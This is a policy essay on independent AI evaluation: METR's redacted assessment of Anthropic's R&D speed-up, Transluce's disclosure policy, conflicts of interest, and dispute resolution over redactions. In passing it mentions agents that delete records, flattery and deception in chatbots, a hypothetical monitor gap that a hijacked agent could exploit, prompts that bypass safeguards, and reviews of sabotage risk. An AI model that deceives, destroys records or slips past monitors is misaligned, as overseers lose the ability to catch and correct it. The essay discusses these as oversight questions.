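METR was free to share its main conclusions, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the important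 evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This protects its business, but there is also a safety argument for it. If AI research is already moving dangerously fast, a detailed account of how one company doubled its speed could help the others catch up and make the race worse.

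The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. The conclusion therefore depended heavily on METR's judgement, which outsiders could not check against the evidence.

Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) against relying on an evaluator's judgement. Cotra accepts that outside scientists must trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that the scientists should be able to read the evidence and form their own view on difficult scientific questions. Cotra adds that publishing evidence lets competitors copy good safety practices and makes it easier to spot an evaluator that is too friendly to the company. Cotra concedes that redactions and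 limited staff time make complete openness impossible, and that METR did not share the prompts behind its own investigation of the Hugging Face hack.

Her first benefit conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting, at least where the same facts would help both a rival's safety team and its research team. In the monitor example, the facts useful for safety are easier to separate from those useful for research, because another company could learn to check long sessions without learning what the developer uses them for.

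METR had worked under similar terms before with a better result. In a trial in early 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (2026) quotes METR as explaining that the companies approved which non-public evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. So under a contract of this kind, a developer can leave a report almost intact or remove most of its best evidence.

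Even a heavily redacted assessment can correct a company's public account. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a best estimate of just under two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, but readers could easily have inferred a much lower figure.

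METR has also published unfavourable conclusions. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion and criticised its analytical rigour. Anthropic gave METR more access in October, which suggests that one bad review does not end the relationship.

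### Transluce's disclosure policy and AEF-1

Evaluators have started to publish their own rules. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published norms on security, publishing and conflicts of interest in November 2025. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover.

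Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wrote its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, to be consistent with that requirement. The policy treats security vulnerabilities differently from flaws in a model's behaviour.

A *security vulnerability* must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. Malicious people must also be able to exploit it soon to cause concrete harm, and a specific technical fix must be feasible. The category includes ordinary software flaws and the most serious weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as a prompt that bypasses all of them. Transluce generally tells the developer first and, if the system is publicly available, generally tells the public within 60 days after that. It may wait longer if both sides agree and the developer is trying in good faith to fix the problem. Google DeepMind's researchers gave OpenAI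 90 days before publishing the ChatGPT flaw in 2023.

*Behavioural flaws* include flattery of users, manipulation, deception, and harm to people's mental health. Transluce sets no fixed notice period for these flaws and decides case by case whether to publish and whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to apply it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public.

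This distinction makes sense. If Transluce finds a prompt that unlocks instructions for a cyberattack, publishing it early helps attackers. But if it finds that a chatbot encourages people with eating disorders to skip meals, an early report lets their families choose another product, and there may be no quick fix to wait for.

The invented finding would fall partly into each category. The monitor's six-hour gap looks like a security vulnerability, because someone who had hijacked an agent could exploit it and the developer could fix it. An agent's tendency to delete records without an attacker would be a behavioural flaw, which Transluce could publish immediately.

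Transluce allows itself five exceptions:

1. **Dangerous information.** It may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as help with making biological weapons. It may also give the developer more detail than the public.
2. **Integrity of its tests.** It may keep back some examples, such as part of a set of attack prompts, so that it can later check whether a repair works.
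3. **Uncooperative developers.** It may give no advance notice to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy protecting researchers, or that has repeatedly retaliated against them.
4. **Binding agreements.** A confidentiality agreement or other terms of access may prevent it from following the policy, in which case it will try to keep to its spirit.
5. **Privacy.** It may redact sensitive personal information.

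The fourth exception matters most in the dispute with Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator that works inside a company has almost certainly signed a binding agreement, which overrides the policy in the cases where the evaluator knows most. The 60-day limit also applies only to publicly available systems, while an evaluator inside a company will often study unreleased ones. Transluce's policy therefore gives the public firmer assurances about tests anyone could run than about work that requires a developer's permission.

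A stricter standard could help evaluators negotiate. If the AI Evaluator Forum required its members to refuse contracts that let a developer veto publication, the developer could not go to a more accommodating member. It could still hire a firm outside the forum, but customers and journalists would have a reason to ask why.

### Money and friendships

An evaluator that depends on AI companies may be afraid to use its right to publish. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It does make heavy use of free access to the companies' models. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably survive losing any one company's goodwill.

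Gyges is more worried about personal relationships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. The objection is reasonable, but few people understand these systems well enough to evaluate them, and most of those who do have friends at the companies. METR's disclosure at least lets readers take the ties into account.

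Anthropic's first evaluator of this kind was Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture. The Next Web reported in September that Anthropic was paying for the evaluation, and that Anthropic had said evaluation should not work that way. A paid evaluator on a first contract, whose client must approve its report, has much less freedom than METR.

### The developers' fear of leaks

A developer that lets in an evaluator takes a risk. Six people with employee-like access could learn how the company trains its best model, which could be very valuable to a rival. They might also learn how to bypass its safeguards against biological weapons.

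Attackers also target evaluators. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either case. It called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

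*How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality that guard against careless conversation. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company is developing it, and they refer to it by a codename.

These risks justify screening evaluators, keeping the most valuable files on company computers, and limiting how many people can see them. The risks are a weaker reason to control the final report, because someone who wants to sell a secret to a rival will not put it in a draft for the developer to read first. Reviewing the draft prevents accidental disclosures, but the developer only needs to remove particular secrets to do that.

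### A neutral judge for disputed redactions

Someone who works for neither the developer nor the evaluator could decide whether a particular passage is really secret, but no developer or evaluator appears to have proposed exactly this. METR came close in June 2025, in a preliminary paper on what developers should share about risks. According to PulseAugur's summary of the paper, developers could disclose sensitive information to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries instead of the general public. But these recipients would not decide what an evaluator may publish.

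METR has reviewed the redactions in Anthropic's reports. In October 2025, it compared the public and private versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. In March 2026, it assessed the redactions in a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) lists the four criteria it used, beginning with how much Anthropic had removed. Anthropic let METR publish both assessments, which shows that a developer can accept outside review of its redactions. When Anthropic redacts a report by METR, however, METR is a party to the dispute, so someone else would have to assess the redactions.

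Suppose the developer in the example insists that "29 of 48" is confidential. Each side could propose a wording, and the judge would have to choose one of the two. American baseball settles salary disputes this way because a side that makes an extreme proposal is likely to lose. The evaluator might propose "29 of 48", and the developer might offer "missed more than half", knowing that "sometimes fails" would lose. With either wording, the public would learn that the developer's claim was wrong.

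The judge would need to know whether a detail would help a rival, and most of the people who know this best work for AI companies or have in the past. The developer should not choose the judge alone. Each side could name one person, and those two could choose a third, as companies often do in commercial disputes. The judge would also be one more person who might leak the secret.

Someone who reviews redactions can assess only what the writer included in the first draft. METR's (2026) updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 report did not assess whether the company was right to leave out other non-public evidence. An evaluator can cause the same problem by omitting anything it expects the developer to contest, because no dispute over that material will then reach the person reviewing redactions.

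### The UK's AI Security Institute

Publication rights don't help an evaluator that has no access to the model. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would not be able to test new ones from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

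Anthropic still allowed outside testing. METR had published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 three days earlier. But evaluators that a company selects could not easily replace a government institute, which doesn't need the company's money and can show ministers classified or commercially sensitive results that neither it nor the company could publish.

The institute has depended on developers' cooperation, whereas the European Commission can now demand to test a model. The institute could still make refusals more visible by publishing a list of the models it asked to test, with the date of each request and the developer's answer. The list would reveal no trade secrets and would not need developers' approval.
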